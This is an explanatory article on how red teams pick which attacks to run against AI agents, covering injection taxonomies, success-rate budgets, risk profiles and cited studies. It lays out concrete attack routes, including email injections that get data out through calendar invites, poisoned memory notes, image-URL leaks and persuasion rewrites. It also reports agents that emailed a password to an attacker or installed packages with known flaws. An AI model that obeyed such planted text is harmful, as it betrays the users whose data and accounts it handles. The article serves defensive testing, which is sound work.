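# Choosing which attacks to test when red-teaming an AI agent

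## Why red teams test only part of the attack space

Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find out how it fails. Companies now red-team their AI agents, which can send messages, spend money and change files, so a successful attack can do more than produce bad text. There are far more possible attacks on an agent than any team can run, so every red team tests a selection, and how it chooses that selection affects what its results mean.

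An agent is a language model that acts through tools to carry out a user's task. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that sends an email or runs code. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and instructions. For example, a company might connect an office assistant to its employees' mailboxes. A language model chooses each step, using tools such as "search inbox" and "send message". The harness passes the model's requests to the mail server, stores notes from earlier sessions and may hold a message until the employee approves it. To red-team this assistant, the company's security staff could send hostile emails to a test mailbox and watch what the assistant does.

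Those emails would probably carry a prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker plants in text so that an agent reading it will serve the attacker instead of its user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a typical case. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to forward the last month of internal messages. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden instructions along with everything else and, if the attack works, forwards the messages as though the user had asked it to. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes, so the attack doesn't require a particular victim.

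A jailbreak is a prompt built to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Someone might ask a chatbot for malware, get a refusal, and ask again inside a made-up story whose hero writes the program. Here the person typing is the attacker, whereas in the email case it is the victim. But who is typing doesn't always distinguish a jailbreak from an injection. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers build prompt injections, defines a jailbreak by its target (the model's safety training) and an injection by its mechanism (attacker text that overrides the instructions of a user or an application). Some attacks are both. Getting a shop's support bot to recommend a competitor is only an injection, because it breaks the shop's rules but asks for nothing that the model's developer trained it to refuse.

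### Goal, route, technique and wording

Every injection has a goal, a delivery route, a technique and a wording, and an attacker can change any one of these and keep the rest. The goal is what the attacker wants done, such as forwarding messages or paying a false invoice. The delivery route is how the text reaches the agent, such as through an email, a web page, a shared document or the output of a tool. The technique is how the attack works. An attacker might claim to be the user's manager, or format the text to look like a notice from the mail system. The wording is the exact text the attacker writes, and any technique can be worded in an enormous number of ways.

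Damianakis and Psounis classify attacks in their taxonomy, PIAtlas, by technique alone, which they call "construction". They leave out the attack's goal, how it is delivered, and whether a person or a program found the text. Separating technique from these other factors matters when a team counts its tests. Five hundred rewordings of a claim to be the manager thoroughly test one technique. Moving the claim from an email to a web page tests the same technique through a new route. By this reasoning, several threats that sound new, such as hostile text in a tool's description, are familiar techniques delivered through new routes. A team still has to test those routes, since a harness may handle tool descriptions and emails differently.

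### The size of the space

Red teams can't test every possible wording of an attack. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a modern vocabulary has about 100,000 of them. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a string of 50 tokens can therefore take (10⁵)⁵⁰ = 10²⁵⁰ forms. Nearly all randomly sampled strings would do nothing, and small edits to a known attack tend to produce similar attacks. Even attacks that people write deliberately mostly fail. In Damianakis and Psounis's data, only about 2% of the distinct submissions to two public attack competitions achieved their objective.

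Counting techniques is more reasonable. PIAtlas divides six broad classes into 34 techniques, and those into sub-techniques, which are the recognisable forms a technique takes in real text. The survey lists 131 sub-techniques, and a later version of the taxonomy lists 132. Suppose a team tries all 132 for 10 attacker goals over 5 delivery routes. It makes 50 attempts at each combination, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run and a first wording may fail for incidental reasons. The numbers of goals, routes and attempts are illustrative and modest, but the plan needs 132 × 10 × 5 × 50 = 330,000 agent runs.

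One published sweep came close to that size. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) describe a program that writes one injection for each sub-technique, runs the agent, and then reworks the injections that failed. They ran it on 949 scenarios from AgentDojo, a public test set in which each scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and allowed up to 529 attempts per scenario. Against Qwen3.6-35B, a fairly small model they hosted themselves, the sweep took 305,400 agent runs and 96 hours of GPU time. It would have taken about half a million runs if the program had not stopped at the first success in each scenario.

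The sweep took only 96 GPU-hours, but it was far from exhaustive. The test set fixed the delivery route, and each injection targeted a single sub-technique. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a commercial model, Damianakis and Psounis cut the 949 scenarios to 97. They left out the strongest commercial models because running four attack programs at hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded their budget. Combinations are the larger difficulty. The median attack template in the public collections they labelled for PIAtlas uses three techniques together. There are 8,646 possible pairs of 132 sub-techniques, and testing every pair under the same illustrative plan would take 21.6 million runs. Testing every triple would take more than 900 million. Many of those combinations would make no sense as attacks, but a team cannot always tell in advance which ones.

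The list also keeps growing. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract attacks on running models from 932 research papers published since 2023. After merging duplicate names, they had 2,521 distinct groups of attacks, including jailbreaks. In recent six-month periods, roughly a fifth of newly reported attacks fit no entry in their taxonomy. They treat this as an apparent rate because their extraction misses some attacks, and some that look new may be old ones under another name. Even at a much lower rate, a test that covered every attack on today's list would be incomplete within months.

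### Three meanings of "representative"

A team that cannot test every attack usually says it wants a representative selection. "Representative" can mean at least three things, each suited to a different purpose.

A team can select tests to match the mix of attacks it expects in use. If seven in ten hostile emails will claim to come from a manager, then seven in ten tests should do so. This is ordinary statistical sampling, and it suits a team that wants to estimate expected harm, such as how many of next year's attacks will succeed and how much damage they will do. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a success rate measured on test prompts estimates a probability over a wider distribution of attack goals, so the evaluator has to state that distribution and draw the prompts from it. As an example of this going wrong, they cite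 a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, in which only one of the ten meant to violate a provider's rules on political activity clearly did. For agents, the harder problem is that nobody knows the future mix, and attackers change it once they meet a defence.

"Representative" can also mean that the selection includes every distinct kind of attack at least once, regardless of how common each kind is. The team selects attacks this way to find varied defects for developers to repair, since a rare kind of attack may expose a defect that many common ones would miss. The selection depends on the attack taxonomy the team uses to divide attacks into kinds.

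Finally, a team can select the attacks most likely to break the system, which suits a test of the worst case. Damianakis and Psounis argue that robustness to injection is a worst-case property, because an attacker needs only one technique that works. For each class of attack, there is a share of scenarios in which the agent survives the best available attacker who uses only that class. The agent's worst-case robustness is the lowest of these shares across all classes. A team that tests only some classes may miss the lowest share, so leaving out a class can make the agent look safer than it is but never less safe.

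An example with invented figures shows how the three meanings differ. An agent pays invoices that arrive by email. Three attacks could make it pay a false invoice, and the team has time to test only two.

| Attack | Kind | Share of attacks expected | Chance of success per try |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: email posing as the finance director | authority claim | 70% | 2% |
| B: email posing as the IT department | authority claim | 25% | 10% |
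| C: email text laid out like a system error notice | imitation of a trusted format | 5% | 40% |

To match the expected mix, the team tests A and B, which make up 95% of the attacks it expects. To include every kind, it needs C and one of the two authority claims, and would naturally choose A because it is more common. To test the worst case, it picks B and C. Each choice serves its own purpose but misleads for the others. Weighted by frequency, A and B give a success rate of 4.1%, fairly near the 5.9% for all three attacks. But a team that tested only these two would report a worst case of 10% when the real figure is 40%. Testing B and C reveals that worst case, but their unweighted average of 25% is more than four times the rate the company would see in practice. Picking the worst-case pair also requires some idea of the success rates before testing, which in reality a team has to guess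 from results on other agents.

A search strategy that breaks more scenarios can still miss techniques that work. Damianakis and Psounis gave two strategies 529 attempts per scenario against the same Qwen model. One kept reworking a single strong opening attack and broke 67.0% of the scenarios, using 20 of the 34 techniques in its successful attacks. The other tried techniques from across the whole taxonomy and succeeded with 31 of them, though it broke 42.9% of the scenarios.

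### Success rates and attempt budgets

Those percentages are attack success rates, the share of attempts or of test scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal. Two reports on the same tests can give very different rates if one counts attempts and the other counts scenarios. The attempt budget is the number of tries the evaluator allows, per scenario or in total.

Anthropic reports attack success rates both per attempt and per scenario. In one test of Claude Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 2.68% of the attempts, and at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios (67.5%). Safety filters sent more than half of the requests to an older Claude model, so these figures describe the two models combined.

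If every try had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K tries would be 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 0.0268 and K = 200, that is 99.6%, so practically all 40 scenarios should have broken, but 13 did not. The successes must have been concentrated in the weaker scenarios. An evaluator therefore cannot calculate a scenario rate from an attempt rate with this formula alone, and has to record how success grows with the number of tries.

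Ignoring how many tries each attack gets can reverse the conclusion of a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that had compared two jailbreak methods on one model and reported success rates of 0.31 and 0.89. The method that scored 0.31 got one response per request, while the other got 392, from which a scoring program picked the most promising. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. In a further experiment, they put 160 plain requests with no jailbreak to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers highly variable. The success rate was 0.83. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 0.88 on that model, under a similar but not identical judge.

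The number of attempts allowed in recent work varies by a factor of two hundred. *ConArtist* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate a computer, allowed three. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) allowed five. Anthropic allowed 10 for browser agents and 200 for coding agents, and the AutoPI experiments went up to 601. An agent with a 20% attack success rate after three tries is much more vulnerable than one with the same rate after 200. A high limit can also hide differences between models that are obvious at a low one. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) varied the number of tries and found that a low limit protects stronger models considerably but weaker ones hardly at all, because the weaker ones fail early.

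Evaluators have two fairly easy remedies. The first is to report the success rate at several attempt budgets, as Anthropic does for a fixed collection of attacks from public competitions. Against Claude Opus 5, the rate was 0.4% with one attempt, 3.6% with ten and 4.8% with fifteen. The figures for Fable 5.1, since superseded by a newer version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), were 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0%. The second is to measure effort directly. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) measures how long the first success takes within a budget, because a success rate alone ignores the effort an attack takes.

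Even the number of attempts is an imperfect measure of effort. Damianakis and Psounis found that an AutoPI attempt used about 0.6 seconds of GPU time and a rival program's attempt about 14 seconds, so the same amount of computing allowed 529 attempts per scenario with AutoPI and 32 with the rival. Success also depends on the attacker's skill. When the security firm Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, the attacker's success rate against Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 0.3% to 19.47% of attempts, on the same 40 coding scenarios and with 200 tries per scenario both times.

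The number of tries a test allows should depend on the attacker it imitates. Anthropic calls its 200-attempt tests deliberately permissive, because a real attacker rarely knows the target system and risks detection with every failed attempt. But an attacker who emails one injection to a thousand inboxes gets a thousand tries at finding an agent that complies.

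## Drawing up the agent's risk profile

Before a red team chooses which attacks to test, it needs to know what a successful attack could do. A risk profile describes what an agent can do, what it can reach, who could attack it, by what route, and how bad the result would be. Each profile covers one deployment, because the same model can be nearly harmless in one product and dangerous in another.

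People who build red-teaming tests often skip this step. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of adversarial prompts. Many wrote scenarios with no particular application in mind, or picked data because it was large, available or popular with other researchers. Nineteen of the 22 worked on single exchanges rather than longer conversations. Some who built their own data did start from the product, and one said the first thing to settle was "what is the application?"

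Fifteen of the study's 22 participants were PhD students and three worked in industry, and the study excluded projects on security exploits and code generation. Its finding is therefore better evidence of how public test collections are made than of how a company's security staff test their own agent. But a company that downloads one of those collections may get tests that nobody designed for a product like its own.

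### The fields of a profile

Suppose the office assistant from the previous section manages employees' calendars as well as their mail. The company also offers a document summariser that runs on the same model but has no tools. An employee uploads a file and the model returns a summary. The two products' risk profiles might look like this.

| Field | Email and calendar assistant | Document summariser |
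|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer mail and arrange meetings | Summarise one file |
| Untrusted content | Mail, attachments and invitations from anyone | The file |
| Tools and permissions | Search and read mail, edit the calendar, save notes, send messages, all through the employee's account | None |
| Private data | The whole mailbox, calendar and saved notes | The file |
| Memory | Notes that the harness loads into every session | None |
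| Autonomy | Up to 30 steps per request; also sorts new mail overnight | One response |
| Human approvals | Required for email to outside addresses, but not for internal mail or invitations | None, though the employee reads the summary |
| Users | Employees | Employees |
| Likely attackers | Anyone who can send an email; a dishonest employee | Whoever wrote the file |
| Worst consequences | Stolen mail, or fraud in the employee's name | A bad decision based on a false summary |

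The agent's task determines which actions look normal. An email assistant has to forward messages, so an attacker can disguise a theft as routine work. Untrusted content means any text that an outsider can write, whichever program delivers it. For an email assistant, this includes attachment names and the titles of meeting invitations. It also includes internal wiki pages if contractors can edit them.

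For each tool, the team records what the tool does and what it may act on. A "send message" tool that reaches only colleagues is much less useful to a data thief than one that reaches any address. The team also records all the private data the agent can fetch, including data its task never requires. An attacker who can read a mailbox can also take over the owner's accounts on the many online services that email a password-reset link on request.

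Memory lets an attack outlast the session it happened in. The team needs to know what can cause the agent to save a note, when the harness loads that note, and whether the employee can see and delete it. Autonomy is how much the agent does before a person checks its work. For example, an attacker who sends an email at midnight can expect the assistant to read it during the overnight sorting, with nobody watching.

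The profile should record whether a human must approve the agent's actions, what the approval prompt shows, and who can switch approvals off. An employee has a fair chance to notice a problem if the prompt shows the recipient and full text of a message, but not if it shows only "Send message?"

Users can be attackers, for instance when an employee tries to jailbreak the assistant. They also differ in how easily an agent could harm them. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that their participants tended to assess risk for a generic population, without considering groups such as young people or older adults. This omission matters less for an office tool than for a public chatbot.

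The entry for likely attackers should list what each one can write, what they know about the system and what they want. Finally, the worst consequences should be specific enough to test. For example, "an outsider obtains the prices in an unsigned contract" gives the red team a goal and a clear sign of success, while "data leak" is too vague. Specific consequences also let the team later score each risk by likelihood and harm.

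### What the model can do and what the deployment allows

A model may be able to write a program that deletes files, but it cannot delete any unless the harness lets it run code. The summariser's model has all the abilities of the assistant's model but can use almost none of them to act. A profile should therefore record abilities and permissions separately. A harmful action needs both, so the red team can drop any action that the deployment rules out. But a model needs no tools to write harmful text. A jailbreak that extracts dangerous instructions works as well on the summariser as on the assistant, if the user can get a request to the model.

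The same distinction applies to safeguards, since a model may know about a danger and still not act on it. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, asked coding agents to set up software projects, some of which listed old versions of popular packages with published security flaws. They tested ten such packages three times with each of nine combinations of model and harness. The agent installed the flawed version in all 270 runs, although the models could describe the flaws when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 often named the flaw, but only after installing the package.

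An explicit instruction to check versions raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals on one of the packages from 2 runs in 10 to all 10. So a team should not list "the model recognises unsafe packages" as a safeguard until it has watched the deployed agent refuse one.

### Tracing a route from text to action

The fields list the parts of an attack. The red team then has to work out which parts connect by tracing a path from text an attacker can write to a harmful action. For the email assistant, one such path is a version of the earlier inbox-summary attack.

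1. An outsider sends an email. The mail server accepts mail from anyone.
2. The employee asks for a summary of the inbox, and the "read email" tool passes the outsider's text to the model.
3. The text persuades the model to search the mailbox for contract prices.
4. The model calls "send message" to pass the prices to the outsider.
5. The harness sees an outside address and asks the employee to approve the message.

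This route fails if the employee reads the request and says no. But at step 4, the model could instead create a calendar event, put the prices in its description and invite the outsider. Invitations go out without approval in this deployment, so the calendar server would deliver the prices. A team that wrote down only "outside messages require approval" would miss this second route.

A third route goes through memory. On Monday, an email persuades the assistant to save a note that a supplier's invoices should go to a new address for checking. On Thursday, the employee asks the assistant to deal with an invoice, and the harness loads the note. No hostile email arrives on Thursday, so scanning that day's mail finds nothing. The employee sees an approval request, but it is easy to accept because they have just asked about that invoice. A red team that clears the memory before every test would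 never see this attack work.

A hostile file can reach the summariser's model and distort the summary, but the attack goes no further unless the employee acts on the summary.

The third step in the first route is the hardest to judge without testing, because it depends on how the model treats text from that source. Bagmar and Saraf hid an instruction to use an untrusted package source in a project's requirements file, and their agents caught it in only 25 of 90 runs. When an error message told the agents to install a suspicious package, they refused in all 90. The comparison is loose because the instructions differed in content as well as location, but it suggests that agents are more likely to catch or refuse a malicious instruction in program output than one in a project's own files. A team should test both.

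A team can also mistakenly include routes that no real attacker could use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Gray Swan chose where to place injections in 85 recorded agent tasks involving coding or personal assistance. Each place had to be one that any malicious person could reasonably reach and that accepted text of any length. The first condition is a good general rule for a risk profile. The second makes testing easier but excludes short fields, such as a meeting title with a character limit, which an attacker might still use.

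### Private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel

The first two routes both end in data theft, and both require that the assistant can fetch private data, reads text from outsiders, and has an outbound channel (a way to get information to the attacker). An agent without private data has nothing worth stealing, outsiders can't instruct an agent that never reads untrusted content, and without an outbound channel the attacker receives nothing, even if the attacker controls the model.

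Each feature looks reasonable alone, and different teams may add them at different times. An assistant that only searches the mailbox becomes much more dangerous when someone adds "send message", even if the model and the mail stay the same. One source can also supply two of the three features. A mailbox holds both private messages and text from strangers, so the outbound channel is usually the only feature the company can remove from an email assistant without giving up the product.

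An outbound channel is any action whose effect an outsider can see, such as sending a message or calendar invitation, or editing a shared file. Requesting a web page also counts, because the agent can put stolen text in the URL.

This combination explains data theft but not every kind of harm. An assistant that cannot send anything could still delete a week of meetings because an email contained an instruction to do so. The combination is most useful for ruling out tests, because a team can skip data-theft attacks once it has confirmed that the agent lacks one of the three parts.

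### Generating tests from an agent definition

Writing tests by hand for every outcome and route takes a long time. *SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) automates part of this work. It starts from broad categories of risk, such as leaking sensitive information, and an agent definition, which consists of a model and the tools it can call.

A language model first uses the list of tools to propose specific bad outcomes within each category, such as leaking a password or a social security number. It then writes several tests for each outcome. A test contains the user's request, the content the agent will find (an email, for example), the sequence of tool calls that would lead to the harm, and a note of whether that content is hostile. The note identifies the risk source, which is either the user or the environment. In the first test of one pair, the user asks the assistant to email their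 social security number to a friend. In the second, the user only asks it to check the mail and do whatever is required, and a message in the inbox requests the number.

The generator receives the tests it has already written for an outcome, with instructions to make each new test differ in its tool sequence or hostile content. This prevents it from repeatedly rewording the same test.

Zhou and colleagues tried this on 16 simulated agents built from 12 toolkits, including email, banking, travel and calendars. They tested each agent on four risk categories, with six outcomes per category and five tests per outcome, for a total of 1,920 tests. For comparison, a simpler generator wrote 30 tests per category in one step, without seeing its earlier ones. The table shows the average number of distinct tool sequences for each agent and category.

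| Method | Distinct tool sequences | Tests with hostile content |
|---|---|---|
| One step, no view of earlier tests | 15.6 | 53.5% |
| Outcomes first, no view of earlier tests | 18.3 | 52.5% |
| SIRAJ: outcomes first, with earlier tests in view | 28.4 | 51.7% |

Zhou and colleagues summarise the gain in coverage as about twice as many tool sequences and 2.5 times as many risk outcomes. The table gives a ratio of 1.8 for tool sequences, and most of that gain comes from showing the generator its earlier tests. The gain in outcomes depends on how many the team requests. The main experiment requested six per category, slightly fewer than the 6.68 distinct outcomes already in the simpler generator's 30 tests. SIRAJ's advantage appears when the team requests more outcomes, up to 15 in their experiments, and each extra outcome needs its own tests. The balance between hostile users and hostile content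 stayed roughly even in all three sets.

SIRAJ also produced far more variety than Agent-SafetyBench, a fixed public test set that averaged 5.8 distinct sequences per agent and category. Most of that advantage came from running more tests. Agent-SafetyBench has only 429, and when Zhou and colleagues cut SIRAJ's tests to the same number, its average fell to 6.6.

These counts refer to the tool sequences that the generator planned. Zhou and colleagues found that agents running GPT-5-mini carried out the whole planned sequence in 63.5% of successful attacks, and the bulk of it in most of the others.

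Agents refuse many of these first tests because the harmful intent is obvious. In its second stage, SIRAJ rewrites a failed test up to three times, using persuasion strategies from a list, such as urgency or false authority. With DeepSeek-R1 as the rewriter and GPT-5-mini as the target, independent rewrites succeeded on 34.2% of the tests that the agent had first refused. Showing the rewriter its earlier attempts raised this to 37.8%, and showing it what the agent had done in response raised it to 45.6%. Zhou and colleagues then trained a much smaller model on R1's successful attacks. Across five combinations of model and system prompt, its success rate averaged 51.2%, compared with 25.4% before training and 45.2% for R1. It still did worse than R1 on agents whose tools were all new to it, so a trained attacker may not do as well on an agent with unusual tools.

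In one published example, an email assistant first clicked a link in a fake security notice but warned the user not to enter a password. After two rewrites of the test, it looked up the password and emailed it to the attacker. But SIRAJ had rewritten the user's request as well as the hostile email, and the request told the assistant to hand over the password if asked. An outsider controls only the email, so if the profile names outsiders as the likely attackers, the team should keep the user's request fixed and ordinary. Otherwise, the test will overstate what outsiders can do.

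An agent definition is also much less detailed than a full profile. It doesn't list approvals or who can write to each data source. The simulated agents also had no large stores of real files or mail. A team can use SIRAJ's method to suggest outcomes and tool sequences, then remove those that its own deployment rules out.

### Finding routes in the code

A company that has its agent's source code can search it for attack routes. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses two AI agents for this purpose. The Analyzer searches the code for a path from something an attacker controls to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or sending data out. It records the entry point, the operation, the lines of code that connect them and the conditions that must hold. The Exploiter then attacks a running copy, using only the interface a real attacker would have,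 and a separate program checks whether the attack succeeded.

One route it found in AutoGPT, an open-source agent, shows why reading the code helps. AutoGPT had a tool for copying a code repository from a web address chosen by the model. The tool checked that the address used a secure connection, but accepted any site. It then inserted the user's GitHub name and access key into the address and connected. An attacker who could get the model to choose a site they controlled would receive the key. A description such as "copies a repository" would not reveal that the tool sends credentials to whatever site the model chooses. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, opened the same file during its own audit but did not report the problem.

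Liang and colleagues tested AgentXploit on 72 known vulnerabilities in 12 open-source projects. Averaged over three runs, it found and exploited 59.3% of them. Codex, running on the same underlying model, exploited 38.4% with its default token allowance and 46.3% with the same allowance as AgentXploit. Only 13 of the 72 can be exploited through outside content that the agent reads later, such as a retrieved document, which is the route that matters most for an email assistant. AgentXploit succeeded on 59.0% of these and Codex, with its default allowance, on 28.2%, but 13 cases are too few for a precise comparison.

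For AgentXploit, finding a route was harder than using it. In the first run, it failed on 29 vulnerabilities, and in 20 of those the Analyzer had never reported the route. When Liang and colleagues gave the Exploiter a description of the vulnerability, it succeeded in 88.0% of cases. The difficult part is therefore discovering which input can reach which dangerous tool, so a profile that only lists inputs and tools is not enough. In the one project where Liang and colleagues checked every report, two of the five routes the Analyzer reported did not exist, so a route in a profile remains a hypothesis until somebody tests it.

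### Checking the profile against the running agent

Teams without the source code have to learn about the agent from outside. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, covers this in its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (October 2026). The manual has eight phases. Planning, reconnaissance and attack surface mapping come before any attack, followed by exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. *AI security testing*, a separate guide from the OWASP AI Exchange, similarly puts understanding the model and its deployment before searching for threats.

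NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases as they stood in the July draft. During reconnaissance, testers gather information about the target's design and defences, for instance by inferring its model family from how it refuses unsafe requests. During surface mapping, they chart every point where someone could reach or influence the system, along with data flows, the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts, and the guardrails. They then compare this map with published lists of threats to produce a test plan. In the later persistence phase, they check whether an attack can survive beyond one session by corrupting the agent's memory.

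The harness needs as much attention as the model. Bagmar and Saraf gave coding agents identical projects whose setup instructions pointed to an untrusted package source, and changed only the harness. When the source was on the local machine, Claude Opus 4.8 caught the attack in all 10 runs through Claude Code but in 9 of 30 through GitHub's Copilot CLI. When the source was on an outside website, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better through Copilot CLI, catching the attack in all 10 runs, compared with none of 10 through Claude Code.

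Bagmar and Saraf attribute the first result to Claude Code's pause for approval before it runs a command, and the second to security instructions in Copilot CLI's system prompt. Those explanations are plausible, but each comparison changed the whole harness, so it cannot show which part was responsible. The results show that neither harness is always safer, and that a team cannot assume results from one harness will hold for another.

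TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model in AI security* (2026) describes a second experiment, in which the firm Lasso Security ran 1,000 attacks using five models and two harnesses. Lasso varied the attacking agent's harness and kept the targets the same, so the results mainly show how well an agent attacks, not how well it resists attack. The two harnesses had nearly equal success overall, but some models did much better with one than with the other. Kimi K2.6 succeeded 22 times with one harness and only once with the other, where a translation layer between the model and the harness cut its attacks to a single turn.

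Lasso found that a content filter blocked about 20 attacks sent through one harness but none sent through the other on the same tasks, because the two harnesses formatted their requests differently. A company that changes its harness should therefore test its filters again.

A profile drawn only from documentation will get some of this wrong. It may list an approval step that an administrator has switched off. Bagmar and Saraf ran Copilot CLI with settings that execute commands automatically, so their deployment differed from that of a developer who leaves approvals on. Documentation may also describe a check without saying how little it covers. Liang and colleagues found that another AutoGPT safeguard checked only the first word of a command before the whole command ran, so an attacker could put a forbidden operation after a permitted word.

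Other errors come from parts that nobody documented. One of Lasso's harnesses added 7,041 characters of its own instructions to the system prompt, and the other sent 28,595 characters of tool descriptions, so the model received a lot of text that the developer had not written. The summariser could also have an overlooked outbound channel. If its window displays images from the web, a hostile file could get the model to include an image whose address contains text from the summary, and the employee's browser would send that text to the attacker's server. This matters when the attacker wrote only part of the file, such as a comment in a shared contract, and wants to see the rest.

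Documentation can also overstate the risk by listing tools that the company has disabled. A team that relies on this documentation will waste tests on actions the agent cannot take.

Some simple checks catch many of these errors. The team can log the complete request sent to the model, including everything the harness adds. It can put a made-up secret in a test mailbox, ask the assistant to send it through each tool, and record which attempts reach an outside address and which trigger an approval. It should also record the model and harness versions and repeat the checks when either changes.

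## Sorting attacks into classes and measuring coverage

Once a red team knows which routes lead to harm, it needs a list of the kinds of attack it could try along them. A taxonomy provides this list by sorting attacks into classes. The team can then measure coverage, the share of those classes that its tests include. Because coverage depends on how the taxonomy divides attacks, the same tests can give high coverage under one taxonomy and low coverage under another. Measuring coverage also can't reveal that the tests are missing a kind of attack if the taxonomy has no class for it.

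Three taxonomies from 2026 classify attacks by different properties. Damianakis and Psounis's PIAtlas sorts injections by how the attacker builds the text. Iyer and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal and which defence the attack gets past. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues' *The Devil is in the Context* describes each injection by nine yes-or-no properties, several of which depend on the user's task and the system under attack.

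### PIAtlas: how the attacker builds the text

PIAtlas holds the attacker's request fixed and classifies attacks by what else in the text they change to make the model comply. Damianakis and Psounis describe a model as making six decisions about a piece of text: how to read it, which source to attribute it to, how to rank it against other instructions, how to weigh the reasons for complying, how to judge the request within a situation, and what form of response to choose. This is a simplified account of behaviour, and they do not claim that the model's internal structure follows these steps. Each decision depends on one part of the text, and each part defines one class of attack.

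| Class | What the attacker changes | Example | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Telling the agent to drop its earlier instructions | 7 |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Laying out text like a system notice or tool result | 5 |
| Obfuscation | How easy the text is to read | Encoding or translating the request | 8 |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claiming to be the user's manager | 7 |
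| Scenario framing | The situation | Telling the model that it is in a simulation | 4 |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Forbidding the model to refuse | 3 |

The class of a borderline attack depends on which part of the text it changes. For example, a claim of authority is social engineering if it appears in ordinary prose, but structural spoofing if it uses a fake system tag.

Damianakis and Psounis call the number six a heuristic. To check it, they compared PIAtlas with 44 earlier schemes containing 1,488 categories. Of these, 779 matched at least one PIAtlas class, and the other 709 described something else, such as the attacker's goal. None required a seventh class. They did the matching themselves, so this is weaker evidence than an independent check.

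A new class will enter the taxonomy only if it changes a part of the text that no existing class covers, calls for a different kind of defence, and appears in at least three independent public sources or incidents. This rule keeps the taxonomy stable, but it also lets a team report 100% class coverage while a new kind of attack is already spreading.

To see which classes existing tests use, Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into PICorpus, a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. They labelled 8,663 of these, of which 4,663 are templates from thirteen benchmarks (public test sets) and 4,000 are a sample from LLMail-Inject, a public competition to attack an email assistant. They counted a benchmark as covering a class if at least 5% of its templates used it. By this measure, InjecAgent and ASB each cover two of the six classes, and AgentDojo and AgentDyn each cover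 four. Researchers often use these four benchmarks to evaluate agent defences, but none of them contains any scenario framing, so a defence can score well on all four without being tested against an attack that invents a situation.

### The target and technique matrix

Iyer and colleagues include jailbreaks as well as injections. They sorted the attacks from their 932 papers into a taxonomy with 507 leaves, which are its most specific entries. The papers supplied attacks for 401 of the leaves. Iyer and colleagues added the other 106 from security literature and their own reasoning about threats.

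They then placed every leaf in a matrix of four targets and six techniques. The targets are bypassing the model's safety training, hijacking the system or its tools, stealing information and disrupting the service. Each technique column groups attacks that get past the same defence. An attack belongs under "obfuscation" if decoding every disguise would stop it, and under "indirect injection" if perfectly separating outside data from the user's instructions would stop it. "Cross-modal" attacks use images or sound to avoid safety measures designed for text. "Model internals" covers attacks on the model's architecture or internal representations.

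The table shows the number of leaves in each cell. A tick means that at least one of three main benchmarks tests the cell, and a tick in brackets means that a benchmark tests it with only a few methods.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass safety training | 78 (✓) | 108 ✓ | 125 ✓ | 53 (✓) | 0 | 13 |
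| Hijack system or tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 ✓ | 0 |
| Steal information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 ✓ | 13 |
| Disrupt service | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

The three benchmarks are HarmBench, which tests jailbreaks, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test injections against agents with tools. Together they cover at most 6 of the 24 cells (25%), or 4 without the two bracketed cells. Three more jailbreak benchmarks added no new cells. In the table by Iyer and colleagues, HarmBench shares no cells with the other two main benchmarks, but InjecAgent and AgentDojo test the same two cells. This contradicts the paper's statement that the main three have no cells in common.

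None of the six benchmarks tests attacks that disrupt a service. Papers in the collection report such attacks, including one that made reasoning models use up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. The benchmarks check only what a model writes or does, so they would not detect an attack that only raises the cost of running the model. Testing for such attacks requires new prompts and new measurements, such as tokens used and time taken.

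All three main benchmarks date from 2024, and Iyer and colleagues did not examine private test suites, which may cover more. The audit therefore shows gaps in widely used public tests but can't show that nobody tests those cells.

### Why the same benchmarks cover 25% or 80%

Iyer and colleagues also calculated coverage by leaves and got about 80%. Five of the six covered cells contain 409 of the 507 leaves (78 + 108 + 125 + 53 + 45), or 80.7%. The sixth, stealing information through indirect injection, contains no leaves, although the inbox attack in which an email makes an assistant forward private messages belongs there.

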